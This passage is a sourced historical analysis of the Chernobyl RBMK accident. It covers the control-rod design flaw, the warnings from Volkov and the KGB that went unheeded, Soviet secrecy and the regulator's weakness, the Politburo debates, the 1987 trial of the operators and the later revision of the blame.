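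The authorities had another opportunity to correct the fault on 28 December 1984, when the Interdepartmental Science and Technology Council on Nuclear Power approved two expert commissions' plans to bring existing RBMK-1000 units partly into line with the safety rules. According to the Shteynberg Commission, the plans did not address characteristics of the reactor that later played an important part in the accident. The Commission does not list these omissions, but the rods in Unit 4 remained unchanged. In June 1986 the council's chairman was Anatoly Aleksandrov, the director of the Kurchatov Institute. If he already held the post in 1984, he led both the institute that had warned about the rods and the council that approved plans leaving the fault in place.

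Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the Soviet authorities announced changes to the remaining RBMKs. They reset the upper stops so that every rod, except the shortened ones that came in from below, stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This removed nearly all the water under the displacers without replacing any rods. They also raised the minimum ORM from 15 to 30 and ordered 30 additional absorbers for each core. Larger modifications followed over the next few years.

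| Proposal of 1983–84 | Position in April 1986 | After the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on withdrawing rods completely | Absent from the operating rules | Upper stops kept rods 1.2 m inside the core |
| No water under the displacer | Proposed only | New manual rods with longer absorbers |
| Film-cooled rod channels | Not in use | Used for 24 new fast emergency rods |
| Analysis using the rods' measured characteristics | Not done | Three-dimensional computer models of the accident |

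Engineers also altered the rod drives, which cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They eventually put 80 to 90 additional absorbers in each core and raised the normal ORM to between 43 and 48, which reduced the effect of losing all the coolant from about +5β to about +1β. The absorbers consumed neutrons, so the reactors needed more highly enriched fuel. Resetting the stops and keeping more rods inserted also used up neutrons, which may help explain why nobody had hurried to make those changes before.

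The Shteynberg Commission took the speed of these announcements as proof that the designers had understood the dangers and known how to reduce them. The speed is good evidence that they knew how to reduce the dangers, since most of the remedies came from existing proposals. It is weaker evidence that they had understood the dangers before the accident, because by June 1986 they could have learned about them from the explosion.

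### The defence that nobody foresaw the danger

The IAEA's advisers reported an apparently widespread view before 1986 that the conditions in which the effect mattered "would never occur". This view was hard to defend even at the time, because the Kurchatov Institute had described how the loss of one turbine could produce those conditions, and the Leningrad operators had worked with an ORM well below 15 in 1975.

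These conditions could arise without anyone breaking a rule. The Shteynberg Commission gave the example of a reactor running at full power with a normal ORM of 26 when a disturbance in the power grid makes the automatic system reduce its thermal power to between 200 and 300 megawatts, as the procedures allowed. After about an hour, xenon could have brought the ORM below 15. Any attempt to shut the reactor down then, by hand or automatically, could have ended like the one on 26 April.

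A better defence is that, as the Shteynberg Commission supposed, nobody had calculated what the effect could do. Dyatlov, who had a strong motive to accuse the institutes of knowing everything, wrote that they apparently knew of the effect but "did not have a clear notion" of it. He thought their failure to act was hard to understand otherwise.

The calculation was also difficult because it required a three-dimensional model of neutrons, heat and water changing together, and Soviet specialists first had such models only shortly before the accident. Even in 1991 their three best models gave very different answers. In one, the reactor's power rose to 3.5 times its initial level after the rods started to move, and in another it rose to about 80 times. None reproduced the emergency signals that the instruments had recorded after three seconds. NIKIET maintained in 1990 that the rods alone could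 not have caused the explosion. Krayushkin and Davydova (2018), in *Thirty Years after the Chernobyl Accident*, concluded from newer calculations that the rods were the trigger. Each view suits the institute it came from to some extent, since NIKIET designed the rods and Krayushkin and Davydova work at the Kurchatov Institute.

An analysis in 1984 might therefore have failed to predict an explosion. But the Kurchatov Institute had asked for the limit on withdrawn rods because the analysis did not yet exist. The uncertainty explains why the designers did not foresee the disaster but does not excuse leaving out a temporary precaution that both institutes had recommended.

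## Vladimir Volkov and other specialists who criticised the RBMK

The Kurchatov Institute called for a faster shutdown system in 1976 and warned about the control rods in December 1983, but the Shteynberg Commission did not name the physicists behind either statement. Vladimir Volkov, who worked at the institute, is the best-documented individual critic. In 1987 he wrote an analysis of the accident that the commission quoted at length. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, is the only source for the claim that Volkov had also proposed repairs long before the accident and complained to the institute's director when nobody acted.

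### Volkov's proposals and his memo to the director

Dyatlov writes in his memoir, *Чернобыль. Как это было* ("Chernobyl: How It Was"), that Volkov noticed serious weaknesses in the RBMK's core and control system. Alone and with colleagues, Volkov proposed specific improvements, including a fast-acting emergency shutdown system. For several years his immediate superiors, A. Ya. Kramerov and A. K. Kalugin, did nothing about them. Volkov then wrote a memo to Anatoly Aleksandrov, the institute's director and the scientific head of the RBMK project. Aleksandrov wrote an instruction on it: "Comrade Kalugin, urgently call a meeting in my office." By April 1986 the meeting had still not taken place.

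If this is right, Volkov first sent a technical memo to the people responsible, which was the ordinary route, and then complained to higher authorities. But Dyatlov gives no date or reference number for the memo, quotes only Aleksandrov's instruction, and admits he does not know exactly what Volkov proposed. At the start of the book he promises that he can document every fact or say where the documents are, but he does neither here. He never worked at the institute, so he must have heard the story from someone else, probably Volkov. He also had a strong motive to repeat it, because he had been convicted over the accident and a Kurchatov physicist who blamed the reactor supported his case.

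Part of the story has independent support. The Shteynberg Commission listed an independent fast shutdown system among the "clear technical proposals" that existed before the accident, so it is quite plausible that one of the institute's physicists had worked out a version. Because the institute itself had asked for such a system, Volkov was asking it to act on a view it already held rather than defying its scientific opinion.

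Kramerov's part is harder to judge. Borec, the trainee who saw the Leningrad restart in 1975, remembered him as the man who took the problem seriously and wrote to the head of NIKIET about it. Kramerov may have pressed the designers in the 1970s and given up later, or he may have made efforts that Volkov never saw.

A fast shutdown system might have saved Unit 4. The one engineers installed after the accident can remove about twice as much reactivity as the old rods may have added that night, although this comparison ignores the extra steam and the uneven power in the core. Volkov's version may not have been as powerful. Dyatlov also does not show that Volkov knew before 1986 that the rods could add reactivity, but the steam effect alone was reason enough to want a faster system.

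Dyatlov adds that Volkov had nobody left to write to, since Aleksandrov was also president of the Academy of Sciences. This is an exaggeration, because Volkov wrote to the prosecutor's office and Mikhail Gorbachev after the accident. But going to either of them about a working reactor would have been a much bigger step.

Aleksandrov knew an accident was possible. Grigory Medvedev (1989), in *Chernobyl Notebook*, writes that a year before Chernobyl, Aleksandrov told officials of the Ministry of Power that God was still sparing them a "Pennsylvania", meaning an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, was writing from memory, and the remark concerned nuclear power in general. In 1990 Aleksandrov gave an interview to the magazine Ogonek, published in English as Beletskaya (1990), *Former Academy President Aleksandrov on Chernobyl,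 Sakharov*. Dyatlov complained that Aleksandrov was still blaming the staff in the interview, and wrote a reply, which Ogonek did not print.

Dyatlov's memoir is more informative than the official inquiries about NIKIET's 1984 proposal to let operators withdraw no more than 150 rods completely. The IAEA's advisers thought that everyone had forgotten it. Dyatlov agrees that the limit was missing from the main operating procedures, but he says that it was included in two lower-level instructions, one for running the reactor and one for its control system, with the approval of both institutes. It applied when the ORM was low and the neutrons were concentrated near the bottom of the core. Dyatlov argues that his shift did not break it, because the power in Unit 4 peaked near the top. This argument suits him, but he also admits, against his own interest, that the station had some written notice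 of the limit. That admission makes him a little more credible as a witness, though not on events inside an institute where he had never worked.

### What Volkov did after the explosion

According to Dyatlov, Volkov gave his documents to the prosecutor's office after the accident because he was convinced that the reactor, not its staff, had caused the explosion. Aleksandrov had never held the meeting about the memo, but this time he reacted at once, and the institute stopped letting Volkov in.

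Dyatlov does not say whether Volkov lost his job or how long the ban lasted. Exclusion could end a career, because, as Dyatlov explains elsewhere in the book, nuclear specialists who lost their clearance for secret work had almost nothing left to do. By contrast, Borec and Fuks, who had raised the alarm at Leningrad, later rose to better posts. One likely reason for the difference is that they spoke to managers inside the industry, whereas Volkov gave evidence to prosecutors who were deciding whom to charge.

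The Interdepartmental Science and Technology Council on Nuclear Power met on 2 and 17 June 1986 to settle the causes of the accident. Aleksandrov chaired both meetings. Dyatlov lists Volkov's arguments among those the council rejected, so Volkov must have acted quickly. By the end of May, a group of specialists from the operating side had also identified the rods as the cause.

Volkov then wrote to Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. In response, the authorities set up a review group under V. A. Sidorenko, the deputy chairman responsible for reactor safety at the nuclear regulator. According to Dyatlov, the group "practically" confirmed that the reactor was unfit for use. In its covering letter, however, the group criticised Volkov for giving too little weight to the operating procedures. Dyatlov took these procedures to mean the rule that the ORM must not fall below 15 rods.

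This criticism had some basis, because the reactor might well have survived if the staff had kept to the rule. But the 1974 safety rules required an alarm for any dangerous departure from normal operation, and there was none for a low ORM. Dyatlov was indignant that a regulator would accept a sentence in a manual as a substitute for an alarm and an automatic shutdown.

Four and a half years after the accident, representatives of the Kurchatov Institute came to agree with Volkov on this point. In a passage that the Shteynberg Commission quotes, they wrote that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions". They traced the industry's earlier belief that correct instructions were enough to the Soviet Union's military reactors, which had run for many years without accidents. They concluded that a reactor must shut down automatically when a critical quantity passes its limit.

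### The 1987 paper

Volkov's paper *The Chernobyl Accident: Origin and Lessons* is much firmer evidence of what he thought, although he wrote it after the accident. The Shteynberg Commission used a long extract from it as a concise statement of the accident's causes. Dyatlov prints the same passage in Russian and attributes it to Volkov.

Volkov identified three physical causes of the Chernobyl accident: the graphite displacers on the control rods, the large void effect, and the extremely uneven distribution of power that developed in the core. He considered the uneven power one of the most important. In such a large core, power could surge in one part while the rest produced little. The control rods moved too slowly to contain such a surge, and the void effect made it steeper. This explanation covers more than the rods alone and connects Chernobyl with the Leningrad accident.

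In Volkov's view, the operators had not determined the scale of the accident. He attributed the scale to "a lack of understanding, primarily on the part of the scientific managers", of how steam affected reactivity. By scientific managers he meant the Kurchatov Institute, his own employer. He believed this ignorance had led to incorrect operating procedures and false confidence in the shutdown system. He wrote that the system could not cope even with design basis accidents, the emergencies that a plant's designers must show it can survive.

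Volkov also listed how the analysis had failed:

- Research on the physics of the core was extremely poor.
- When different methods of calculation gave different results, the scientific managers ignored the discrepancy.
- Nobody carried out experiments under conditions close to those in a real reactor.
- Nobody analysed the specialist literature properly.
- The scientific managers gave NIKIET incorrect methods of calculation.

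The last charge is more serious in Dyatlov's Russian text than in the IAEA's translation. In the Russian, the scientific managers also handed over their own duties of justifying the physics of the core and the safety of the whole plant. If Volkov was right, the body that should have checked the designers' work left the designers to check it themselves.

The Shteynberg Commission's report supports the charge about conflicting calculations well. The designers believed that the reactor would shut itself down after a pipe burst, based on a curve in which reactivity rose to +2β as the water thinned out, then fell below zero once the core was nearly dry. Even on this curve, reactivity went well above the 1β threshold. Calculations made in 1980 and 1985, before the accident, and again in 1987 gave about +5β for the dry core instead. Dyatlov mentions a NIKIET report that still stated that emptying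 a hot core always reduced reactivity.

The charge about experiments also fits the other evidence. Dyatlov says scientists advised the stations to measure the power coefficient near full power. This coefficient is the change in reactivity caused by a change in power. It became dangerous at low power, so the stations were measuring it where they were least likely to find the problem.

Volkov also criticised the Ministry of Power. He wrote that it had passively operated unstable reactors for years and had paid too little attention to certain alarms. These had repeatedly indicated that power was too high or rising too fast after an emergency shutdown had begun, when it should have been falling. The alarms may have been early signs of the positive scram effect in working reactors, in which case the evidence was not limited to the 1983 start-up tests. But the extract gives no dates, stations or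 readings, and some of the alarms could have been false.

Volkov concluded that "an accident such as that at Chernobyl was inevitable". He did not calculate a probability, so this is a judgement and not a result. It makes most sense as a statement about many reactors over many years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 reactors each have a 1 per cent chance of a runaway in any year. Over 20 years they run for 300 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one accident is:

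1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An accident somewhere is then nearly certain, though it remains unlikely at any particular station on any particular night. The Shteynberg Commission was slightly more cautious. It thought the RBMK's properties probably made emergencies inevitable, but that the Chernobyl accident might not have happened if the staff had run the test at 700 megawatts as planned.

### Other critics, and the story of the thirty flaws

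Dyatlov names two other specialists alongside Volkov: B. G. Dubovsky, from the nuclear research centre at Obninsk, and A. A. Yadrikhinsky, a nuclear inspector. He calls all three lone enthusiasts who were bringing out the real causes of the disaster against the resistance of "doctors and academicians". Dyatlov wrote this about five years after the accident, when describing how the official explanation came under attack. His remark is evidence that Dubovsky and Yadrikhinsky challenged the verdict on the operators, but not that either man warned anyone before 1986.

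Some popular histories make a more dramatic claim, that scientists found over thirty flaws in the RBMK in the early 1970s, that nobody corrected any of them before the first reactor started, and that at least one official lost his job for drawing attention to them. Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016), an extract from a 2006 magazine article, repeats the claim and cites David Marples's introduction to *No Breathing Room*, another book by Medvedev. The claim cannot be traced further. Marples attributed the concern to several scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, but he named neither them nor the official, and he qualified the number of flaws with "reportedly".

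The claim could be true. Aleksandrov expected the first RBMK to reveal faults, and thirty open problems would not be surprising in a new type of reactor. But we cannot tell from the number alone how serious the flaws were, or whether they included the void effect or the control rods. The nearest official count came much later and covered breaches of regulations rather than open problems. In 1991 the Shteynberg Commission listed nine articles of the nuclear safety rules that the design of Unit 4 had broken, along with similar requirements in a second set of regulations. The dismissed official was probably not Volkov, because Dyatlov says Volkov was excluded after the accident.

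Russian Life also credits two inspectors from the regulator, Yevgeny Simonov and Yuri Laushkin, with a warning in 1983. They reportedly issued formal notices during a special inspection of Chernobyl, calling the reactor type dangerous and predicting a serious accident sooner or later. Laushkin later stood trial with the station's managers. According to the magazine, the court sentenced him to two years and he died in prison. The station and the regulator should both have kept copies of any formal notices, and Laushkin would have had an obvious reason to cite them in his defence. The article cites no such document, and without one the story is weak evidence.

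Marples reports that in the spring of 1986, shortly before the explosion, the journalist Lyubov Kovalevska published a warning about Chernobyl in the newspaper *Literaturna Ukraina*. Her article concerned faults in the building work. The explosion did not confirm what she had written, because it resulted from the reactor's design and the way the staff operated the reactor.

| Claim | Date | Type of evidence |
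| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkov's proposals and memo to Aleksandrov | Before the accident, exact dates unknown | Memoir |
| Volkov's approach to the prosecutor and exclusion from the institute | After the accident | Memoir |
| Volkov's letter to Gorbachev and the Sidorenko review | After the accident | Memoir |
| Volkov's paper on the causes | 1987 | Later official citation, with the same text in a memoir |
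| Dubovsky's and Yadrikhinsky's criticism | After the accident | Memoir, in a single sentence |
| Thirty flaws and a dismissed official | Early 1970s | Popular retelling |
| Simonov's and Laushkin's notices | 1983 | Popular retelling |
| Kovalevska's article | Spring 1986 | Popular retelling of a published article |

Archives could still improve some of these grades. The prosecutor's files, for instance, should contain whatever Volkov handed over. But Kopchinsky and Shteynberg (2011), two former Chernobyl engineers, warn in their history *Чернобыль* that many documents no longer exist and that the book relies largely on memory.

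### The television version

The 2019 television series *Chernobyl* presented the critics differently to a large audience. Its makers invented a nuclear physicist as one of the main characters and had Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation to the IAEA in 1986, reveal the truth. In HBO's synopsis of the fifth episode, *Vichnaya Pamyat*, he has publicly blamed the operators and now weighs the consequences of telling the truth at Dyatlov's trial.

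The archive publisher Gale (2019) compared this with a Financial Times report from August 1986 and found that Legasov had criticised the reactor at the Vienna conference, a year before the trial. Dyatlov, however, accused Legasov's delegation in Vienna of concealing completed calculations which showed that the shutdown rods could add about 1β of reactivity. On either account, Legasov's criticism came after the explosion, so the courtroom scene is not evidence that anyone warned about the reactor beforehand. Viewers who want to check the drama against the memories of people who worked at the station may have to search for them, as the Russian edition of Kopchinsky and Shteynberg's book had a print run of only 500 copies.

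## How Soviet institutions contained the warnings and blamed the operators

Most of the people who warned about the RBMK told someone who had the power to act. Their warnings failed largely because of how the Soviet state organised nuclear power. After the explosion, the same arrangements made it easy to blame the operators.

### Accidents kept secret

On 9 September 1982 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 1 were starting the reactor after an overhaul when a fuel channel burst. *Чорнобильське досьє КҐБ* ("The KGB's Chernobyl Dossier"; Bazhan, Kohut and Boriak, 2020) describes the consequences, using the files of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Radioactivity rose to tens of times the natural level on the station's grounds and to hundreds of times around a village 5 kilometres away. The authorities hid this from the public. Unit 1 stood idle for three months, and the station lost 1.8 billion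 kilowatt-hours of electricity and more than 33 million roubles.

Investigators from Soyuzatomenergo, the production group in charge of nuclear stations, found about 20 gross breaches of the operating rules and held the staff responsible. The IAEA's advisers later wrote that this accident and the one at Leningrad in 1975, whose cause the authorities had also concealed, pointed to major weaknesses in the reactors and in how people ran them, but very little changed as a result.

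Secrecy also left people at the top badly informed. According to notes of a July 1986 meeting of the Politburo (1986), the Communist Party's ruling committee, the minister of power, Anatoly Mayorets, complained that nobody had studied either accident. He also said that nothing had escaped from the reactor in 1982, which the KGB's files contradict. Either he did not know that one of his ministry's stations had contaminated the land around it, or he chose not to tell the country's leaders.

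### Two ministries and a weak regulator

Complaints about the reactor's design had to pass from the Ministry of Power, which ran most of the stations, to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. In October 1981 the KGB's Kiev office reviewed Chernobyl's 29 emergency shutdowns since 1977 and attributed eight to the staff and the rest to technical faults. It also noted repeated complaints about unreliable parts of the RBMK's control system. These had gone to three organizations that had not designed the reactor: Soyuzatomenergo, the Ministry of Power, and Gidroproekt, the institute that designed the station as a whole.

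At the Politburo meeting, Shasharin, a senior official at the Ministry of Power, said that neither the staff nor the ministry had known the reactor could run away. When asked whether he had known earlier that it was unreliable, he said yes, but there was nothing about it on paper. He explained that there had been great resistance and that Aleksandrov had been against it. Both answers could be true if the ministry distrusted the reactor without knowing exactly how it could fail. They also suggest that some doubts about the RBMK never became written warnings.

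The nuclear regulator could have carried information between the two sides. But it had been a separate body for only about three years before the accident, and the Shteynberg Commission, in Annex I of the IAEA report, said it was not independent even then. It was still part of the state apparatus that built the stations and generated the electricity. As late as 1991 it had no legal basis and too little staff and money. The regulator's representative told the Politburo that officials knew when they approved the RBMK that steam and rising temperature could both add reactivity. Inspectors had never properly investigated how dangerous this was. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, wanted to give inspectors absolute rights of access because nobody was letting them in anywhere.

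In practice the designers reviewed their own work. NIKIET wrote the safety report for the reactor, Gidroproekt drew on it for the safety report on Chernobyl's second pair of reactors, and NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute then approved the result. In May 1986 Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that the Kurchatov Institute was the only one of its kind and that nobody in the leadership had known what went on there. He called this a "dangerous monopoly", made worse because Aleksandrov headed both the institute and the Academy of Sciences. Foreign specialists could not provide an independent check either. Gorbachev said that October that the Soviet Union had sent no delegations to nuclear safety conferences for ten years.

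### The production plan

In May 1976 Pyotr Neporozhny, the minister of power, met his department heads at Chernobyl and demanded that they start Unit 1 that year "at any price". On 9 July the acting head of the local KGB office warned his superiors that a December start was impossible and that attempting it could contaminate the surroundings. The reactor started in September 1977. Bazhan and colleagues think the leadership probably listened. If so, this was one of the few warnings in the files that worked, though the site was so short of labour and equipment that it might have missed the date anyway.

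Commissioning a unit before work on it was finished could cause problems later. The turbine test of April 1986 should have come before Unit 4 entered commercial operation, because the designers counted on a slowing turbine to power the pumps in an emergency. Engineers had tested this on Unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. They tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. The Shteynberg Commission did not say why Unit 4 entered operation without the test. In May 1986 the KGB recorded hearsay that the builders had handed the unit over early to please the party.

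NIKIET had chosen a gentle shutdown because it wanted to keep generating electricity, and the same priority shaped other safety systems. One protection setting would shut the reactor down when the water in the steam separators fell too low, but the operator had to switch to this setting by hand. The designers explained in writing that if the switch were automatic, ordinary disturbances would cause a complete shutdown. Whenever the designers gave a safety function to a person instead of a machine, they also created a rule that the person could later be guilty of breaking.

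### What the KGB knew and told the party

In 1972 the KGB opened a file on the construction of Chernobyl. By 1986 it was using 90 agents and 119 other informants there. The original aim was to guard against sabotage and theft, but the informants included specialists who complained about their work, and the KGB passed on many of their complaints.

The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent the best-known report to the party's Central Committee in Moscow on 21 February 1979. *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (Andropov, 1979) describes the building work on Unit 2, where columns in the turbine hall stood up to 100 millimetres out of line and wall panels up to 150. A construction manager had told workers to fill in the earth around foundations with damaged waterproofing, so groundwater could enter the building and carry radioactivity out. In the first nine months of 1978,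 170 people had been hurt at work. In another translation, *Shortcomings in the Construction of the Chernobyl AEhS* (Andropov, 1979), Andropov closes by saying that he is reporting "for purposes of information", and he does not ask anyone to act.

The Central Committee probably did more with the KGB's report than file it away, although Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* states that it did only that. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a report on the same subject from the head of the committee's machine-building department, dated a month later, but does not show whether any repairs followed. In Kiev, the Ukrainian party leader Vladimir Shcherbitsky had received a similar report in January. He sent a coded telegram to Neporozhny proposing an inspection, passing the problem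 to the minister who had demanded a start no matter what.

The explosion happened in a different unit, and none of these building faults caused it. The KGB's later reports dealt more directly with the reactor. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, dated 20 May 1983, the Moscow KGB officer Samoilov (1983) called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous stations in the country. He worried that a main pipe could burst. The water could escape in 10 to 25 seconds, and the older RBMKs had neither a system to flood the core nor a protective shell to contain a leak. He thought adding a shell to an RBMK was practically impossible. Samoilov wrote this half a year before tests revealed the positive scram effect, and he did not mention the control rods.

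In 1984, according to Bazhan and colleagues, the KGB gathered information on design defects in the RBMK and its "extremely low" level of safety. Their summary does not connect this information with the rods either. The summary is good evidence that the KGB knew the reactor had a bad reputation among specialists, but not that it understood how the reactor could explode. The editors advise readers to treat the documents critically, since each officer who wrote one may have had a career or an institution to protect.

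The number of accidents is harder to interpret than it looks. Gorbachev told the Politburo that Chernobyl had had 104 accidents in five years, while the KGB counted 9 accidents and 68 equipment failures in three. They were evidently using different definitions. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, quotes the head of the government's accident commission, Boris Shcherbina, who reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power units from 1981 to 1985, 381 of them at RBMK stations:

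381 ÷ 1,042 ≈ 37%

The regulator's representative said that about 40 per cent of Soviet nuclear stations used RBMK reactors. On these rough figures, RBMKs did not shut down unusually often. But the number of shutdowns could not show the danger, which was what could happen during one.

The KGB also enforced the secrecy that kept its own information from being useful. LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), an article based on the same archive, criticizes the KGB for taking its reports to the party instead of to specialists. On the night of the explosion, one officer's job was to block telephone calls from the area. By 11 May, the general leading the Ukrainian KGB's investigators had concluded that gross breaches of the working rules caused the explosion, although the KGB had been collecting information about the reactor's defects for years.

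### Two warnings in print

Some criticism of nuclear power did appear in public. In a 1979 discussion in the party journal *Kommunist*, Nikolai Dollezhal, the head of NIKIET and the RBMK's chief designer, objected to building nuclear stations in densely populated areas. Gorbachev recalled in 1986 that people had declared Dollezhal incompetent, humiliated him at a press conference in front of foreign reporters and "shut his mouth". If Dollezhal could not safely argue about where to put reactors, a junior physicist had little reason to think he could argue in public about how they worked.

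Lyubov Kovalevska also warned publicly, in a March 1986 article on the building work at Chernobyl. At the time, the KGB was secretly reporting similar problems in the construction of Unit 5. Neither her warning nor Dollezhal's concerned the void coefficient or the control rods.

### The Politburo session of 3 July 1986

Three days after the explosion, Gorbachev told colleagues that the cause was probably the "subjective factor", meaning people, not the equipment. By 3 July he had changed his mind and told the Politburo that the staff were to blame for the accident, but that its scale came from the physics of the reactor. A shorter typescript of Politburo notes has the same sentence, though both sets of notes probably come from the same note-taker.

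Shcherbina's commission had reached a similar conclusion. It found gross violations by the staff, but it also called RBMKs "potentially dangerous" and held the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute partly responsible. The officials in the room defended their own organisations. Yefim Slavsky, the minister of medium machine building, called the RBMK a good, durable reactor and asked why anyone had needed that "idiotic experiment". His deputy, Meshkov, said it was safe to keep running and building such reactors if the staff followed the rules strictly. Gorbachev accused him of defending the honour of his uniform. Mayorets replied that the reactor broke the safety rules and that a similar accident would have happened sooner or later, even with ideal upkeep.

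Gorbachev had his own interests to protect when he said that the Central Committee could have prevented the accident with correct and timely information, and that everyone had kept the subject secret from it. He may well be right about the rods, since no known report about them reached the committee. But Andropov had written to the committee about Chernobyl in 1979, and Savranskaya observes that Gorbachev attacked the choice of sites near cities as if the party leadership had never approved them.

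Mayorets also said that foreign scientists had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the Soviet delegation was supposed to lie to the IAEA. Gorbachev answered that secrets would only harm the country, and asked for as much openness as possible.

### What Legasov told the Vienna meeting

Valery Legasov, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, presented the Soviet account to the IAEA in Vienna at the end of August. He had his own reasons to be cautious about the reactor's reputation. Gorbachev reminded the Politburo that Legasov had signed a newspaper article describing nuclear power as a model of safety. At the Politburo's July session, however, Legasov said plainly that the RBMK did not meet safety requirements on the most important points.

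The Soviet delegation was also partly frank in Vienna. Experts who had read its report told the Los Angeles Times (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*) that it put human error first but admitted that the design had made the accident hard to manage. The delegation acknowledged that steam could add reactivity but did not reveal that the shutdown rods could too. It described the accident as an improbable series of violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and did not try to work out alternatives, though they knew that other explanations were possible.

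Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible scenarios in May and June. It confirmed only one, in which the descending rods added reactivity and the steam effect then multiplied the power. The same institute prepared the report for Vienna. If Shteynberg is right, Legasov was almost certainly in a position to know about the rods, but this does not prove that he saw the calculations and decided to suppress them. Shteynberg does not know why the delegation's account differed from the Politburo's. He guesses that Medium Machine Building persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

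Technical analysis abroad began to expose the omission. Just before the explosion, the power in Unit 4 had peaked near the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel was less burned and the steam effect therefore weaker. As a result, some foreign analysts could not reproduce the surge that the Soviet delegation had described, so they looked for another source of reactivity and proposed the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, but the Soviet report to that conference still blamed the staff. An internal Kurchatov Institute report called the operators' violations the primary cause, but elsewhere said it was "fairly obvious" that only the rods could explain the data.

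In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that Chernobyl had stopped being an active theme in anti-Soviet propaganda since the Vienna meeting. By that measure, the Soviet account had worked. Legasov stayed protective of the industry. In June 1987 he objected to moving nuclear stations further from towns, arguing that this would encourage the wrong attitudes in the population. He died the following year, before the official account changed.

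### The trial of 1987

The penalties proposed for both sides at the July session were very unequal. Gorbachev wanted to expel V. P. Brukhanov, Chernobyl's director, from the party and leave the rest to the prosecutors. Yemelyanov, one of the RBMK's designers, was to lose his post, as was the head of the regulator. Gorbachev proposed reminding Slavsky that he had ignored scientists' warnings, and reminding Aleksandrov of his guilt.

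The people convicted in 1987 all worked for the plant or the regulator. According to LB.ua, the court gave Brukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and his deputy Anatoly Dyatlov up to ten years in prison. Shift supervisor Boris Rogozhkin received five years, Alexander Kovalenko, the head of the reactor workshop, three, and Yuri Laushkin, the regulator's inspector, two. Before the trial, the Politburo had discussed whether to let journalists into the courtroom.

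The prosecutors had opened the case under an article on breaches of safety rules at "explosion-hazardous" enterprises. That choice is hard to reconcile with the designers' repeated assurances that the reactor was extremely safe. The Shteynberg Commission contrasted the outcome with the American response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. One of the operators there had also made wrong decisions, but nobody prosecuted him, and he later wrote about how engineers should design for people under pressure.

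### How Soviet specialists corrected the account

By 1989 A. A. Yadrikhinsky, an inspector at the regulator, had concluded that the designers' breaches of the safety rules were the root cause of the Chernobyl accident. Shteynberg, who also worked there, told the regulator's chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had evidence against Legasov's report. Malyshev warned him that an investigation could have serious political consequences and must rest only on verified information, then put him in charge of it.

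Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the managers of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to supply the recorded plant data and also withheld the staff's operating logs. His team found both in the evidence from the criminal case. The team also had the plant computer's records, which specialists had decoded on a similar machine at the Smolensk station. Georgy Kopchinsky, who headed the government's nuclear energy department, could not openly support the inquiry but asked managers not to obstruct it.

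Only Shteynberg's side of this dispute is on record here, but he credits some people at the two institutes, which makes him more believable. He says specialists from Medium Machine Building produced most of the important studies, some at his request, and Kurchatov employees gave crucial help.

Several of the accusations from Vienna did not survive the commission's inquiry and the IAEA's revision of 1992.

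| Accusation of 1986 | Finding of 1991–92 |
| --- | --- |
| The staff ran the reactor below a permitted minimum of 700 megawatts | No such minimum existed before the accident |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade this, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | The rules required them to block it at low power, and the signal might have set off the explosion earlier |
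| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They let the ORM fall too low | Confirmed, but the staff did not know the main reason why it was dangerous |

Even the two revised accounts differ in places. The advisers accepted that the staff had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling, but the Shteynberg Commission still counted the disconnection as a violation, because two sets of instructions contradicted each other.

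Soviet officials were still restricting access to Chernobyl papers as the state collapsed. In the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the journalist and parliamentary deputy Alla Yaroshinskaya recalls trying to copy secret Politburo papers on the accident in December 1991. An official told her to ask permission from the organisation that had classified them, the Communist Party, which had already been banned. She copied them at a newspaper office instead.

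### The remaining case against the operators

In May 1986 Aleksandrov had apparently told Gorbachev that any reckoning should start with himself, but by Dyatlov's account he was still blaming the staff in his 1990 *Ogonek* interview. Slavsky had argued this view most bluntly at the Politburo, saying that the rules called for 26 rods in the core and there were five. Specialists later put the figure at about 8, but he was right that the crew had gone far below the limit. On this view, every powerful machine is dangerous under some conditions, and the operators' job is to avoid them.

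The IAEA's advisers agreed with part of this, but still judged that the operators had acted badly. When the crew could not reach the power planned for the test, they changed the procedure on the spot and carried on, although they knew the plant was far from its intended condition. The advisers called this the "most reprehensible" part of the crew's conduct. They also thought it a bad sign that the staff had left the emergency cooling disconnected for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power.

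Their most serious technical point is that withdrawing nearly all the rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even if NIKIET had designed the rods properly, because the rods would have started too far from the regions with many neutrons. The advisers believed that any reactor operator should avoid this position instinctively. But the Shteynberg Commission pointed out that other Soviet reactors allowed operators to withdraw their manual rods completely, so an engineer trained on one of those would have learned that it was safe.

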